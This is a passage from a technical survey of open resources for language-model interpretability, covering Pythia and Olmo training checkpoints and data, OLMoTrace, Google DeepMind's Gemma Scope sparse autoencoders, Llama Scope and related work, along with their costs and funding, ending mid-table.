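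Individual attention heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Near the end of training, a head in layer 5 that predicted the next item in a sequence weakened, and one in layer 11 took over. The model's performance stayed stable through these changes, so testing only its outputs would not have revealed them.

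Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the method of solving the task had changed along with the heads. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, induction heads detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads then direct the name-mover heads away from that name, and the name movers copy the other one. Copy-suppression heads lower the repeated name's score.

They scored each link in this chain by dividing the damage from disabling the heads in question by the damage from disabling everything that could have played the same part. If the first reduced the gap by 1.5 points and the second by 2, the link would score 75%. After the circuit formed, the scores stayed stable to the end of training. Most were above 50%, and those for the name movers and copy-suppression heads were above 70%. The scores were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

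Studying only the finished model would have revealed which heads performed the task at the end of training, but not that other heads had performed it earlier. This matters for anyone who wants to monitor a model by watching particular heads, because further training could shift the task to different ones.

### Experiments on the training text

The circuit study needed checkpoints and a shared body of training text. Other experiments also need the exact order in which the model was trained on that text. Biderman and colleagues used this order to test the common assumption that a model best memorises the text it was trained on last. They prompted a model with the first 32 tokens of each training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. Then they divided the passages, in their original order, into batches of 512 and counted the memorised ones in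 each.

If position makes no difference, memorised passages should turn up at a constant rate, and the number n in a batch should follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ:

P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

With an average of two memorised sequences per batch, for instance, about 14% of batches would contain none and 27% would contain exactly two. If the model had memorised recent text more readily, late batches would contain many more of these sequences than early ones, and the counts would vary more than the formula predicts. The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted the formula very well. A developer therefore can't stop a model from memorising a sensitive document by placing it early in training. Biderman and colleagues suggest placing such documents early anyway, so that the developer can catch any memorisation before the run is over. They admit that the choice of 32 tokens was largely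 arbitrary.

In another experiment, researchers changed the training text. They went back to checkpoints 21 billion tokens before the end and repeated the last 7% of training on the same passages, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. On WinoBias, a test of whether a model links occupations with stereotypical genders, all four retrained models became less stereotyped, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Since nothing else differed, the pronouns must have caused the change, and few experiments on language models support a causal claim about training data so directly.

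### How far findings on Pythia carry over

Researchers still use Pythia, though nobody appears to have counted how many recent interpretability papers do. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models to follow individual features through training. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) used 19 checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) used the public training logs and reported a defect in the checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model.

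These papers all depend on checkpoints or training text, which a finished model doesn't include. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) attributes Pythia's popularity to its consistent architecture and dense checkpoints, which save researchers from training models themselves. The checkpoints also reduce the compute that some methods need. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), each SAE started from the weights of the one trained at the previous checkpoint, so the later SAEs needed at most a twentieth as many training tokens as the first. A group that needs neither checkpoints nor training text has less reason to choose Pythia over a stronger open-weight model such as Google's Gemma.

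Pythia is small and old. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* notes that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and handles only 2,048 tokens at a time. Pythia also was not trained as a chat assistant. Researchers cannot use it to study the mechanisms models use to answer hard questions or conceal things from users, because it does neither.

There is fairly good evidence that simple mechanisms carry over between Pythia models of different sizes. Tigges and colleagues found much the same algorithm in models that differ seventeenfold in size, though the 160-million-parameter model did not use one type of head that the larger ones did. To save computing, they did not search for circuits in the two largest models, which learned the naming task more slowly than the medium-sized ones. They also studied only easy tasks in a single model family,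 and they say that harder tasks may behave differently. One of their results suggests that the family matters. Copy-suppression heads helped Pythia find the right name, but in the circuit first described in another family, such heads made the answer worse.

Other results show that findings from small models may not hold for larger ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared five Pythia models on one task. The four larger models were right at least 92.9% of the time and the smallest between 30% and 67%, and several measurements of the smallest model's circuits also differed from those of the others. Biderman and colleagues report a larger difference. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to depend on how often the relevant terms had occurred in the training text, but only after step 65,000, nearly halfway through training. Smaller models mostly showed no such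 link. A researcher with only the small models, or only the early checkpoints, would have concluded that frequency had little effect.

A Pythia result is a reasonable guess about how a larger model does something that Pythia also does well, but it is of little use for understanding abilities that appear only with size or with later stages of training. Researchers can partly address this limitation by repeating the experiment on a newer model family that also comes with its training data and checkpoints.

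Ai2 released Olmicro for this purpose in November 2026. It comes in five sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, with 1,707 checkpoints, and every size can handle 64,000 tokens at a time. Training the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, so a university group could repeat the whole run. Olmicro is an imperfect replacement for Pythia for two reasons. Pythia's models all trained on the same amount of text, while the largest Olmicro model gets about twelve times as much pretraining as the smallest, so comparing finished models mixes the effects of size and extra training. Also, 80% of Olmicro's layers are recurrent layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads, so circuits made of attention heads may look quite different. Barez and colleagues list transferring methods beyond the standard architecture among the field's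 open problems.

### Olmo 3

Ai2's main family, Olmo 3, is much closer to the models that people use. Its first models appeared in November 2025, with an update called Olmo 3.1 in December, and it comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list what Ai2 released with it:

- a base model, a version for chat and a version that writes out its reasoning before answering
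- the intermediate checkpoints from every stage of training
- the training text, which comes to about 6 trillion tokens for the longest stage, and smaller samples for groups with few chips
- the code for preparing data, training and testing, and the training logs

The later stages of training matter because they turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on adapting answers to the user's variety of a language, used six Olmo models from successive stages: the base model, the model after training on example answers, the model after training on preferences and the final version. Researchers can apply an interpretability method across the stages in the same way to see whether a feature appeared when the model learned to predict text or when developers trained it as an assistant.

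Ettinger and colleagues also give a reason to prefer models whose training data is public. Researchers who use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning usually start from open-weight models whose training text is secret. If that text included the test questions, the model's scores can rise as much with meaningless rewards as with correct ones, so an outsider can't tell from higher scores whether the method worked. Researchers can search Olmo's training text for the test questions. Ai2 also removed overlaps with the tests from the data it released for these experiments.

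The table gives percentage scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for the updated reasoning model. Ai2 ran the comparison itself.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (fully open) | K2-V2 70B (fully open) | Qwen 3 32B (weights only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
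| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 57.7 | 37.3 |

Olmo 3 is competitive with Qwen 3, Alibaba's 2025 model of the same size, but weaker on science and programming. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are much larger and stronger than any model in the table. Even DeepSeek V3, from the end of 2024, has 671 billion weights, about 21 times as many as the largest Olmo 3 model, although it uses only some of them for each token. Olmo 3 narrows the gap between the models outsiders can study fully and the open-weight models that companies release, but the gap is still wide, and the gap with closed models is wider.

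Training the original 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, at a cost that Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million. A typical academic with four H100s would need about 39 years for the same run. The $2.75 million covers only the final recipe. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), exploratory work can account for 82% of a training effort. If that share held for Olmo 3, the full cost would have been about $15 million.

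### Matching an output to its training text

OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, finds the parts of an Olmo model's output that also appear word for word in the training data. Barez and colleagues class it as verbatim attribution and describe it as finding maximal matching spans, which are runs of consecutive words that would no longer match if the next word on either side were added.

Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1932 after six years of work". One training document contains "The bridge opened in 1932" and another contains "after six years of work", but none contains the whole sentence. The search would return those two spans and the documents that contain them. It would not list "six years of work" separately, because that phrase is part of a longer match. Searching trillions of tokens this way requires an index built in advance, and Ai2 can build one only because it has the full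 text.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model relied on them. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the model might have produced it without having seen any particular one of them. OLMoTrace also misses paraphrases. If the model learned the date from a page that read "it was inaugurated in 1932", OLMoTrace would not show that page. These limits apply to the "full traceability back to training data" that Ai2's *Olmo 3* promises. OLMoTrace works best for questions about copying, such as whether a model invented a sentence or repeated it.

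Gradient-based methods measure influence more directly, by estimating how the model would have changed if a training document had counted for more or less. They catch paraphrases but require a lot of computing and many approximations. Retraining with altered text, as in the pronoun experiment, is the most convincing test but requires the most computing.

### Who pays for Olmo

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded Ai2 in 2014. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, his company Vulcan funded it at first and his estate did later. Its main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on instructions Allen left. Ai2 also has a five-year, $152 million award to build fully open models for scientists. The chipmaker Nvidia is contributing $77 million of this, and NSF, the US government's science funding agency, is contributing $75 million. The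 project's computing cluster, which uses Nvidia chips, began operating in May 2026.

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in 2026, and by March Microsoft had hired him for its superintelligence team. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that Hanna Hajishirzi, who led the work on OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna, who worked on models that handle images, moved with him. All three kept their university posts.

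According to GeekWire's sources, the foundation was also replacing general annual funding with grants for specific proposals, and they expected it to favour applications of AI over open foundation models. Applied work can find other sponsors. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for climate projections. Few sponsors have a similar reason to fund a language model whose main advantage is that others can examine it in detail.

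Work on Olmo has continued. Ai2 said it had fully funded its 2026 programmes, and GeekWire reported that the changes would not affect the $152 million award. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original team, returned to lead Olmo research, and Olmicro came out months after the departures. Researchers also have at least one other source of fully open models, the Swiss AI initiative, which published *Apertus 1.5* (2026) in October with its training data, code and a checkpoint for each stage of training after the base model.

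## Gemma Scope: sparse autoencoders supplied by Google DeepMind

Unlike Ai2, Google DeepMind does not publish the training text of its open-weight models, but it has given outsiders a large collection of ready-made SAEs for them. It released Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models in July 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 in December 2025. Researchers who use these SAEs are studying a model with tools made by the same company.

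### The 2024 release

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote in *Gemma Scope* (2024) that the cost of training SAEs was limiting research outside industry. SAEs for modern models take much more compute than probes or steering vectors, so most earlier projects had covered only one place in one layer. Several had also used proprietary models that outsiders could not download. All ten authors worked at Google DeepMind.

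Google DeepMind trained SAEs at three places in each layer. A layer contains a block of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Gemma Scope has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both have been added. An SAE's width is the number of features in its dictionary.

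| Model | Layers | Widths at every layer, all three places | Extra SAEs on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 16,384 and 65,536 | Up to 524,288 at one layer, about 1 million at three |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 16,384 and 131,072 | Up to 524,288 at one layer, about 1 million at three |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | None | 131,072 at three layers |

The two smaller models have 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 and 42 × 3 × 2 = 252 SAEs, or 408 before the extra ones. These have about 25 million features, and the six widest SAEs bring the total above 30 million. Many features probably overlap, so the number of distinct concepts is smaller. The narrowest SAEs trained on 4 billion tokens each, the widest on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. Most come in several versions that differ in how many features are active at once, for a total of more than 2,000 SAEs.

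Nearly all of the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on the base models. When Lieberum and colleagues used these SAEs on the chat version of the 9B model, its predictions got only a little worse, slightly more than with SAEs trained on the chat version. The SAEs reconstructed activations least accurately on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because Gemma's training text was mostly English.

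### How JumpReLU works

Where ReLU keeps every positive number, Gemma Scope's JumpReLU applies a separate threshold θ to each feature:

JumpReLU(x) = x if x is above θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.3 becomes 0 and an input of 5 stays 5. The training loss also changes. It charges for the number of active features instead of their total strength:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

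JumpReLU removes the shrinkage that the French contract illustrated. With λ = 0.1, the single feature for French legal language at strength 5 reconstructs the activation exactly and incurs a penalty of 0.1. Lowering its strength to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 without reducing the penalty, so the loss rises to 0.1025. Using the separate features for French and for legal language incurs a penalty of 0.2, so training still favours the single feature and absorption remains.

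The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change to θ usually changes neither the output nor the number of active features, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to adjust θ. Lieberum and colleagues got around this by calculating gradients as if the jump were a slope within a very narrow band around the threshold.

JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct activations slightly better than other designs for a given number of active features, but human raters found their features about as easy to interpret as those of Top-k SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable way to measure an SAE's quality.

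### What it would cost a university group

Lieberum and colleagues report that eight TPUv3s, an older generation of Google's own AI chips, processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE of width 131,072. The time to train one such SAE follows from that:

1. 8 billion tokens ÷ 4,096 per batch ≈ 1.95 million batches
2. 1.95 million batches × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds, or 24.4 hours
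3. 24.4 hours × 8 chips ≈ 195 chip-hours

An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about eight times that of a TPUv3, so the same work should take roughly 24 H100-hours. Ai2's figures for Olmo 3 ($2.75 million for 1,024 chips over 56 days) imply a price of about $2 per chip-hour, so training the SAE would cost about $50.

Producing the activations costs more. Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 2 × 9 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 working at half its peak speed, about what Lieberum and colleagues achieved on their TPUs, performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would take 80 hours and cost $160. In total, one SAE costs a little over $200 and takes about a day on the four GPUs a typical academic can use.

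Training the whole suite is far more expensive, since it took more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 needed about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, so the suite needed at least 6.3 × 10²². At the same speed, that is about 35,000 H100-hours, which would cost $70,000 or occupy four H100s for a year. The actual cost could easily be two or three times higher, because Lieberum and colleagues trained in 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower on an H100, and because a group without their experience would need more trial runs.

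Storage could cost more than the chips. Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (some 22,500 terabytes) to train many SAEs on the same data. At $20 per terabyte per month, a typical list price for cloud storage, keeping them would cost $450,000 a month. A university group would have to generate activations as needed, discard them afterwards, and run the model again for each new batch of experiments.

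A university group could afford an SAE for one layer, but a suite for every layer would use up a large grant. This matters most to researchers who trace a computation from layer to layer, because they need SAEs or transcoders at every layer.

### Gemma Scope 2

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the coverage to every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes: 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2*, that it had stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights. That is about five times the storage of the first release, and storing it would cost $2.2 million a month at the same list price.

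Alongside the SAEs, the release includes transcoders that imitate the MLP block in every layer. Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, meaning that its output changes in proportion to its input, and features are a clumsy way to represent this part. Some of the new transcoders therefore handle it separately, with a table of learned numbers W_skip:

output ≈ W_dec f + b + W_skip x

Here x is the block's input, f lists the feature strengths, W_dec holds the feature directions and b is a list of offsets. The features only have to account for what the linear part misses.

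Other tools in the release span several layers. A crosscoder learns one set of features for four layers, which helps when a model spreads a concept across layers. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature in one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It needs a separate set of directions for each pairing of a feature's layer with an output layer, which comes to 351 sets for the 26-layer model with 1 billion weights. Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, so outsiders who want them for the larger ones must train their own.

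Every SAE and transcoder also has a version for the chat model. McDougall and colleagues took real users' chatbot questions from public datasets, had Gemma answer them, and continued training the base model's SAEs on the activations from these conversations. They also used Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself. This makes it harder for a specific feature, such as French legal language, to replace a general one, such as French.

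Google DeepMind said it covered the largest model because some behaviour appears only at scale. Its example was a 27-billion-weight biology model, based on Gemma, that helped to find a possible cancer treatment pathway. It acknowledged that it had not trained the tools on that model, so the example is a reason to study large models but not evidence that the tools can explain them.

### An outside test of "reasoning features"

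In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues at the University of California's Berkeley and San Francisco campuses used Gemma Scope 2 and other SAEs to check claims about "reasoning features". Several groups had given this name to features that responded more to text in which a model reasons step by step than to text in which it doesn't. Ma and colleagues suspected that many of these features respond to words such as "wait" and "therefore" rather than to reasoning.

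They selected the features in the same way as the earlier groups. For each feature and passage, they recorded the feature's highest strength on any token. They calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the averages for reasoning text and other text divided by the within-group standard deviation. If a feature averages 6 on reasoning text and 2 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2, d is 2. They kept the 100 features with the highest d.

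To test these candidates, they found the tokens that activated each one most strongly and inserted three of them into passages that contained no reasoning. They put the tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or used them to replace random words. They also tried short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually came before them. A feature that represents reasoning should barely respond to the word "wait" inserted into a recipe. If the inserted tokens raised a feature's average activation from 2 to 4, with a standard deviation of 2, the effect size d would be 1. They counted 0.8 or more as a large effect.

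Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features activated after Ma and colleagues added a few tokens. They classified each feature by its strongest trial, which somewhat biases the result towards finding sensitivity to words. For the features that passed, they then had a language model write passages that activated them without containing reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate them. No feature met all their criteria for representing reasoning.

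Both of these tests change the input text. Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on benchmark questions to test the features' effect on the model, and the scores hardly changed. This result is weaker evidence than the token test, since steering can fail for other reasons, such as a badly chosen strength.

They also offer an explanation. Suppose the activations on reasoning text contain a fixed cue of strength 3, such as the direction for "wait". The rest of the signal varies with the wording and is spread over 100 directions with a strength of 0.3 each, so its overall length is also 3 (√(100 × 0.3²) = 3). With λ = 1, the usual sparsity penalty lowers every strength by 0.5 and sets any that are below 0.5 to zero, which leaves the cue at 2.5 and removes the other 100 directions.

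Their theorem makes this general. If the varied part has size b and is spread at random over n directions, the expected share of its squared size that survives is at most

√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

For b = 3 and λ = 1, the limit is about 12% with 100 directions and under 0.1% with 400. The proof covers an idealised SAE with the usual penalty. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for Top-k SAEs. JumpReLU's penalty should have a similar effect, because it also discards entries that reduce the reconstruction error by less than the penalty they add.

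Google had already trained SAEs for Gemma, so Ma and colleagues did not have to, and they ran their experiments on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. They used the time this saved to test whether the features mean what other researchers thought they meant.

### Who uses the releases

The number of users is unknown. Hugging Face, the site that hosts the files, does not track downloads of Google's *Gemma Scope 2* or of *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, part of the first release, according to notices on their pages. Counts of conference papers would also miss the original paper, which Lieberum and colleagues published at a workshop.

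Individual papers show what people use the SAEs for. Google DeepMind credits the first release with supporting studies of hallucination, of secrets that a model knows and of safer training. Papers from 2026 cover a wide range of other subjects:

- *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used SAEs from all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B to study how safety features overlap with features for particular languages.
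- *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) used them to test safety controls on two sizes of Gemma 2.
- *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) looked for features of literary style and emotion.
- *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, ran Gemma 2 2B with a Gemma Scope SAE on a graphics card with 4 GB of memory.

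In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, independent researcher Chopra (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to study how further training changes a model. He trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on logic, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, and compared their activations with the original's. After the logic training, activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. When he passed both through the same SAE, the similarity of the feature strengths was only 0.557.

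Chopra concludes that raw activations hide large changes in meaning, but thresholds could account for some of the difference between features and activations. If a feature has a threshold of 1 and its input falls from 1.05 to 0.95, its strength falls from 1.05 to 0 while the activation barely changes. Chopra doesn't compare the result with random changes of the same size, which would show how much of the drop to expect anyway.

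He also reports that refusal training disrupts early layers most, with 30 features switching on or off at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But he collected ten features for each direction of change that his method flagged as unusual, so these figures show only that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. He did not test whether the switched features affect the model's answers. Easy access to SAEs lets a single researcher run such a study, but the researcher still has to design the controls.

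Much of the software around the releases comes from outside Google. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page shows how to load the SAEs in a few lines of code with SAELens, an open-source library. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, hosts the interactive demonstrations, and Chopra took his feature descriptions from it. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the SAEs so that users do not have to normalise the activations. They also gave every feature direction a length of 1, so a given steering strength adds a vector of the same length for every feature. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* reports feature directions with lengths from 0.87 to 2.14 in an SAE for a Llama model.

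### Who decides what outsiders study

There is a good case that the releases mainly help outsiders. A student with one modest graphics card can work on any layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the licence on the SAEs lets anyone modify and republish them. The *BioRefusalAudit* project published two versions it had retrained on biology text. Google DeepMind also did not restrict what people could conclude. Lieberum and colleagues ended their paper with a list of open problems, including whether SAEs find a model's true concepts, and Ma and colleagues have since published a critical answer to a closely related question.

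There is also a good case that the releases steer research. Google DeepMind chose the models, the training text, the widths and the type of SAE, and researchers use the results because they are convenient. Of the seven 2026 papers considered here, including *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), five used SAEs for Gemma 2, a model from 2024. Newcomers will also learn on Google's models. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the training course ARENA planned to move its exercises from the first release to the new one.

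The choice of SAE can change a result. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* tested whether deleting features that respond to a single token affects a model differently from deleting random features. On Gemma 2 2B, it found a significant difference in all 26 layers with Gemma Scope, and in 24 of 25 with SAEs of another design, BatchTopK. On Gemma 3 1B, the difference was significant in only 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope but in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK. A researcher who had only Gemma Scope for Gemma 3 1B might have concluded that such features matter in few layers.

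A company can also stop supplying SAEs. The team that announced Gemma Scope 2 also said it had "deprioritized" fundamental research on SAEs. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation lists suites only for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, although Gemma 4 came out in 2026. To study Gemma 4, the *BioRefusalAudit* project had to train its own SAE, which it did within the hackathon. This is consistent with the cost estimate, in which a single SAE is cheap but a full suite is expensive. Google therefore has the least influence over projects that need only one layer and the most over work that traces a computation through the whole model.

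Researchers can also use *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which offers SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models and presents them partly as tools for model development, such as for steering a model's answers. Neither Gemma Scope nor Qwen-Scope covers closed models such as Google's Gemini.

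## Llama: university-trained sparse autoencoders on a model a company can stop releasing

Google DeepMind supplied both the model and the SAEs for Gemma. For Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, outside researchers built most of the SAEs. In October 2024, a group based at Fudan University in Shanghai published SAEs for every layer of one Llama model, which suggests that a university group can do this for a mid-sized model. Doing the same for Meta's newer models depends on Meta releasing their weights. It withheld the weights of its flagship model in April 2026 and released a version of the model six months later.

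### Llama Scope

*Llama Scope* (2024) introduced 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights in 32 layers. The group trained them at the three places in each layer that Gemma Scope covers and added transcoders for each layer's MLP. Each place has one dictionary of 32,768 features and another of 131,072, which are 8 and 32 times the 4,096 numbers in one of Llama's activations. Together, the 256 SAEs (32 layers × 4 places × 2 sizes) have about 21 million features and about 172 billion weights, some 21 times as many weights as Llama itself.

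The Fudan group started from the Top-K design and changed how it selects the k features to keep. A plain Top-K SAE ranks features by strength alone. The Fudan version ranks them by strength times the length of the feature's direction, which is how much the feature adds to the reconstruction. It would keep a feature with strength 4 and a direction of length 2 (a product of 8) over one with strength 5 and a direction of length 1 (a product of 5).

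It also starts training with a large k and lowers it to the final value early on. A feature that is never selected receives no gradient and cannot improve, so starting with a large k gives more features a chance to learn. After training, the group replaced the top-k selection with a JumpReLU threshold. Top-K uses the same number of features for a comma as for a rare technical term, while a threshold can use fewer for the comma.

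To keep costs down, the group trained on activations as Llama produced them instead of storing them on disk, and it could train on a single A100. In 16-bit format, the activations for a billion tokens would fill about 8 terabytes for each place in each layer. The group used text from SlimPajama, a public collection, so others could repeat the work. Google has not published the text it used to train the Gemma Scope SAEs.

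### How good the reconstructions are

The group measured how many features were active, how much of the variation in the activations the SAEs reproduced, and how much worse Llama predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the original. It also tested the SAEs on the chat version of Llama. The usual summary of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²

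Here h̄ is the average activation, and researchers sum the numerator and denominator separately over many tokens before dividing. An SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 0, and one that always returns the average scores 1.

A few very large activations can make FVU misleading. Suppose 99 ordinary tokens each contribute 1 to the denominator and one outlier contributes 901, for a total of 1,000. An SAE that reconstructs the outlier exactly but misses half the variation in the other tokens has an error of 49.5. Its FVU is about 0.05, which looks excellent, but on the ordinary tokens alone it is 0.5.

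*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) retested 44 released SAEs, including some from Llama Scope, and compared their total error with their error on the content that remains after excluding massive activations. For one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, the fraction of variance unexplained rose slightly, from 0.226 to 0.238. Llama Scope left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which should have removed some of the worst outliers. *Qwen-Scope* reports that in two of Alibaba's models the extreme values mostly occur at the first token of a sequence. Alibaba also filtered out very large activations but did not give the exact threshold, so outsiders cannot reproduce its choice of training data.

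### One SAE for several layers

Training a separate SAE for every layer is wasteful if neighbouring layers have similar activations. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) at the University of Milan-Bicocca and the London School of Economics tried training one SAE for each group of similar layers.

They ran 10 million tokens through the model and measured the average angle between the activations of each pair of layers. Then they repeatedly merged the most similar groups of layers. To choose where to stop, they found the largest angular distance within each group and averaged these distances across groups. They used the smallest number of groups that kept the average below 0.2, because errors grew faster above that point. The final layer always had its own SAE, since its activations behaved differently from the rest.

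The saving depends on two costs. Producing the activations costs A, and researchers pay it once however many SAEs they train. Training one SAE costs T. With L layers and G groups, the share saved is:

1 − (A + G × T) / (A + L × T)

For the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, their totals imply that A is about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations and T about 0.67 × 10¹⁸. Sixteen separate SAEs need about 12.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, and six shared ones need about 5.8 × 10¹⁸.

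| Pythia model | Layers | Groups | Operations saved | FVU | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% | 0.108 | 6.01% |
| 410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% | 0.138 | 5.94% |
| 1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% | 0.182 | 6.43% |

The last column shows how much the model's prediction loss rises when the SAE's output replaces the real activation. Separate SAEs did better, by about 0.015 on FVU and 0.62 percentage points on prediction loss. Ghilardi and colleagues call this gap moderate in one place and minimal in another. For the smallest model, the gap is roughly 16% more unexplained variance, which is a lot if the research question depends on rare features.

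It is fairer to compare sharing with other methods that save the same amount of compute. Sharing was clearly better than training a smaller SAE for every layer with equal compute, which raised prediction loss by 7.1% to 8.1%. Dividing the layers into equal groups came close to the researchers' method and gave a lower prediction loss on the smallest model. When a language model wrote and tested explanations for 64 features per SAE, the shared features proved about as easy to interpret. Sharing also leaves fewer features to label, and labeling can cost thousands of dollars.

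Ghilardi and colleagues tested only Pythia and listed Llama among the models to try next. A wide SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has eight times as many weights as one for the largest Pythia model in their study, so at the same rate per weight, training it on a billion tokens would take about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Running Llama over those tokens takes about 16 × 10¹⁸. If each pair of layers could share one SAE, the total for all 32 layers, including running Llama, would fall by about 46%. Nobody knows yet whether Llama's layers are similar enough to share SAEs. The Pythia experiments also depended on a company, the cloud provider Nscale, which supplied the eight AMD chips used for all the SAE training.

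### SAEs from a nonprofit and a start-up

EleutherAI, which built Pythia, has published SAEs for the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Researchers have also used its training library, sparsify, on models other than Llama. Ghilardi and colleagues used it for their experiments, and *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used its default settings to train SAEs for two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

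Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, released SAEs for the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each covers a single layer. The 70B model's SAE reads layer 50 and has about 121 active features per token. Neuronpedia later added Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE, announcing it as the site's biggest model yet, added "by popular demand".

Before publishing its SAEs, Goodfire removed features it considered harmful and features that never activated. Together these made up about 30% of the smaller model's SAE and 3.5% of the larger one's. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which came from the chatbot conversations in the training data. Removing them is understandable for a company that let customers steer models with its SAEs, but it means that a researcher who finds no feature for violence in these files cannot conclude that Llama has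 none. Someone who needs the missing features can train another SAE, because the model's weights are available.

### Meta withholds weights and then releases them

Llama 4 came out in April 2025. Meta then reorganised its AI work under a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and went back to closed models, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. Meta's next flagship model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

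Meta changed direction again in August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model designed to run on a personal computer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as well, and the company did so on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active for any one token.

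The last column of the table shows how many H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, are needed to hold the weights in 16-bit format.

| Model | Released | Weights | Size | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | Open | 8 billion | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | Open | 109 billion | 3 |
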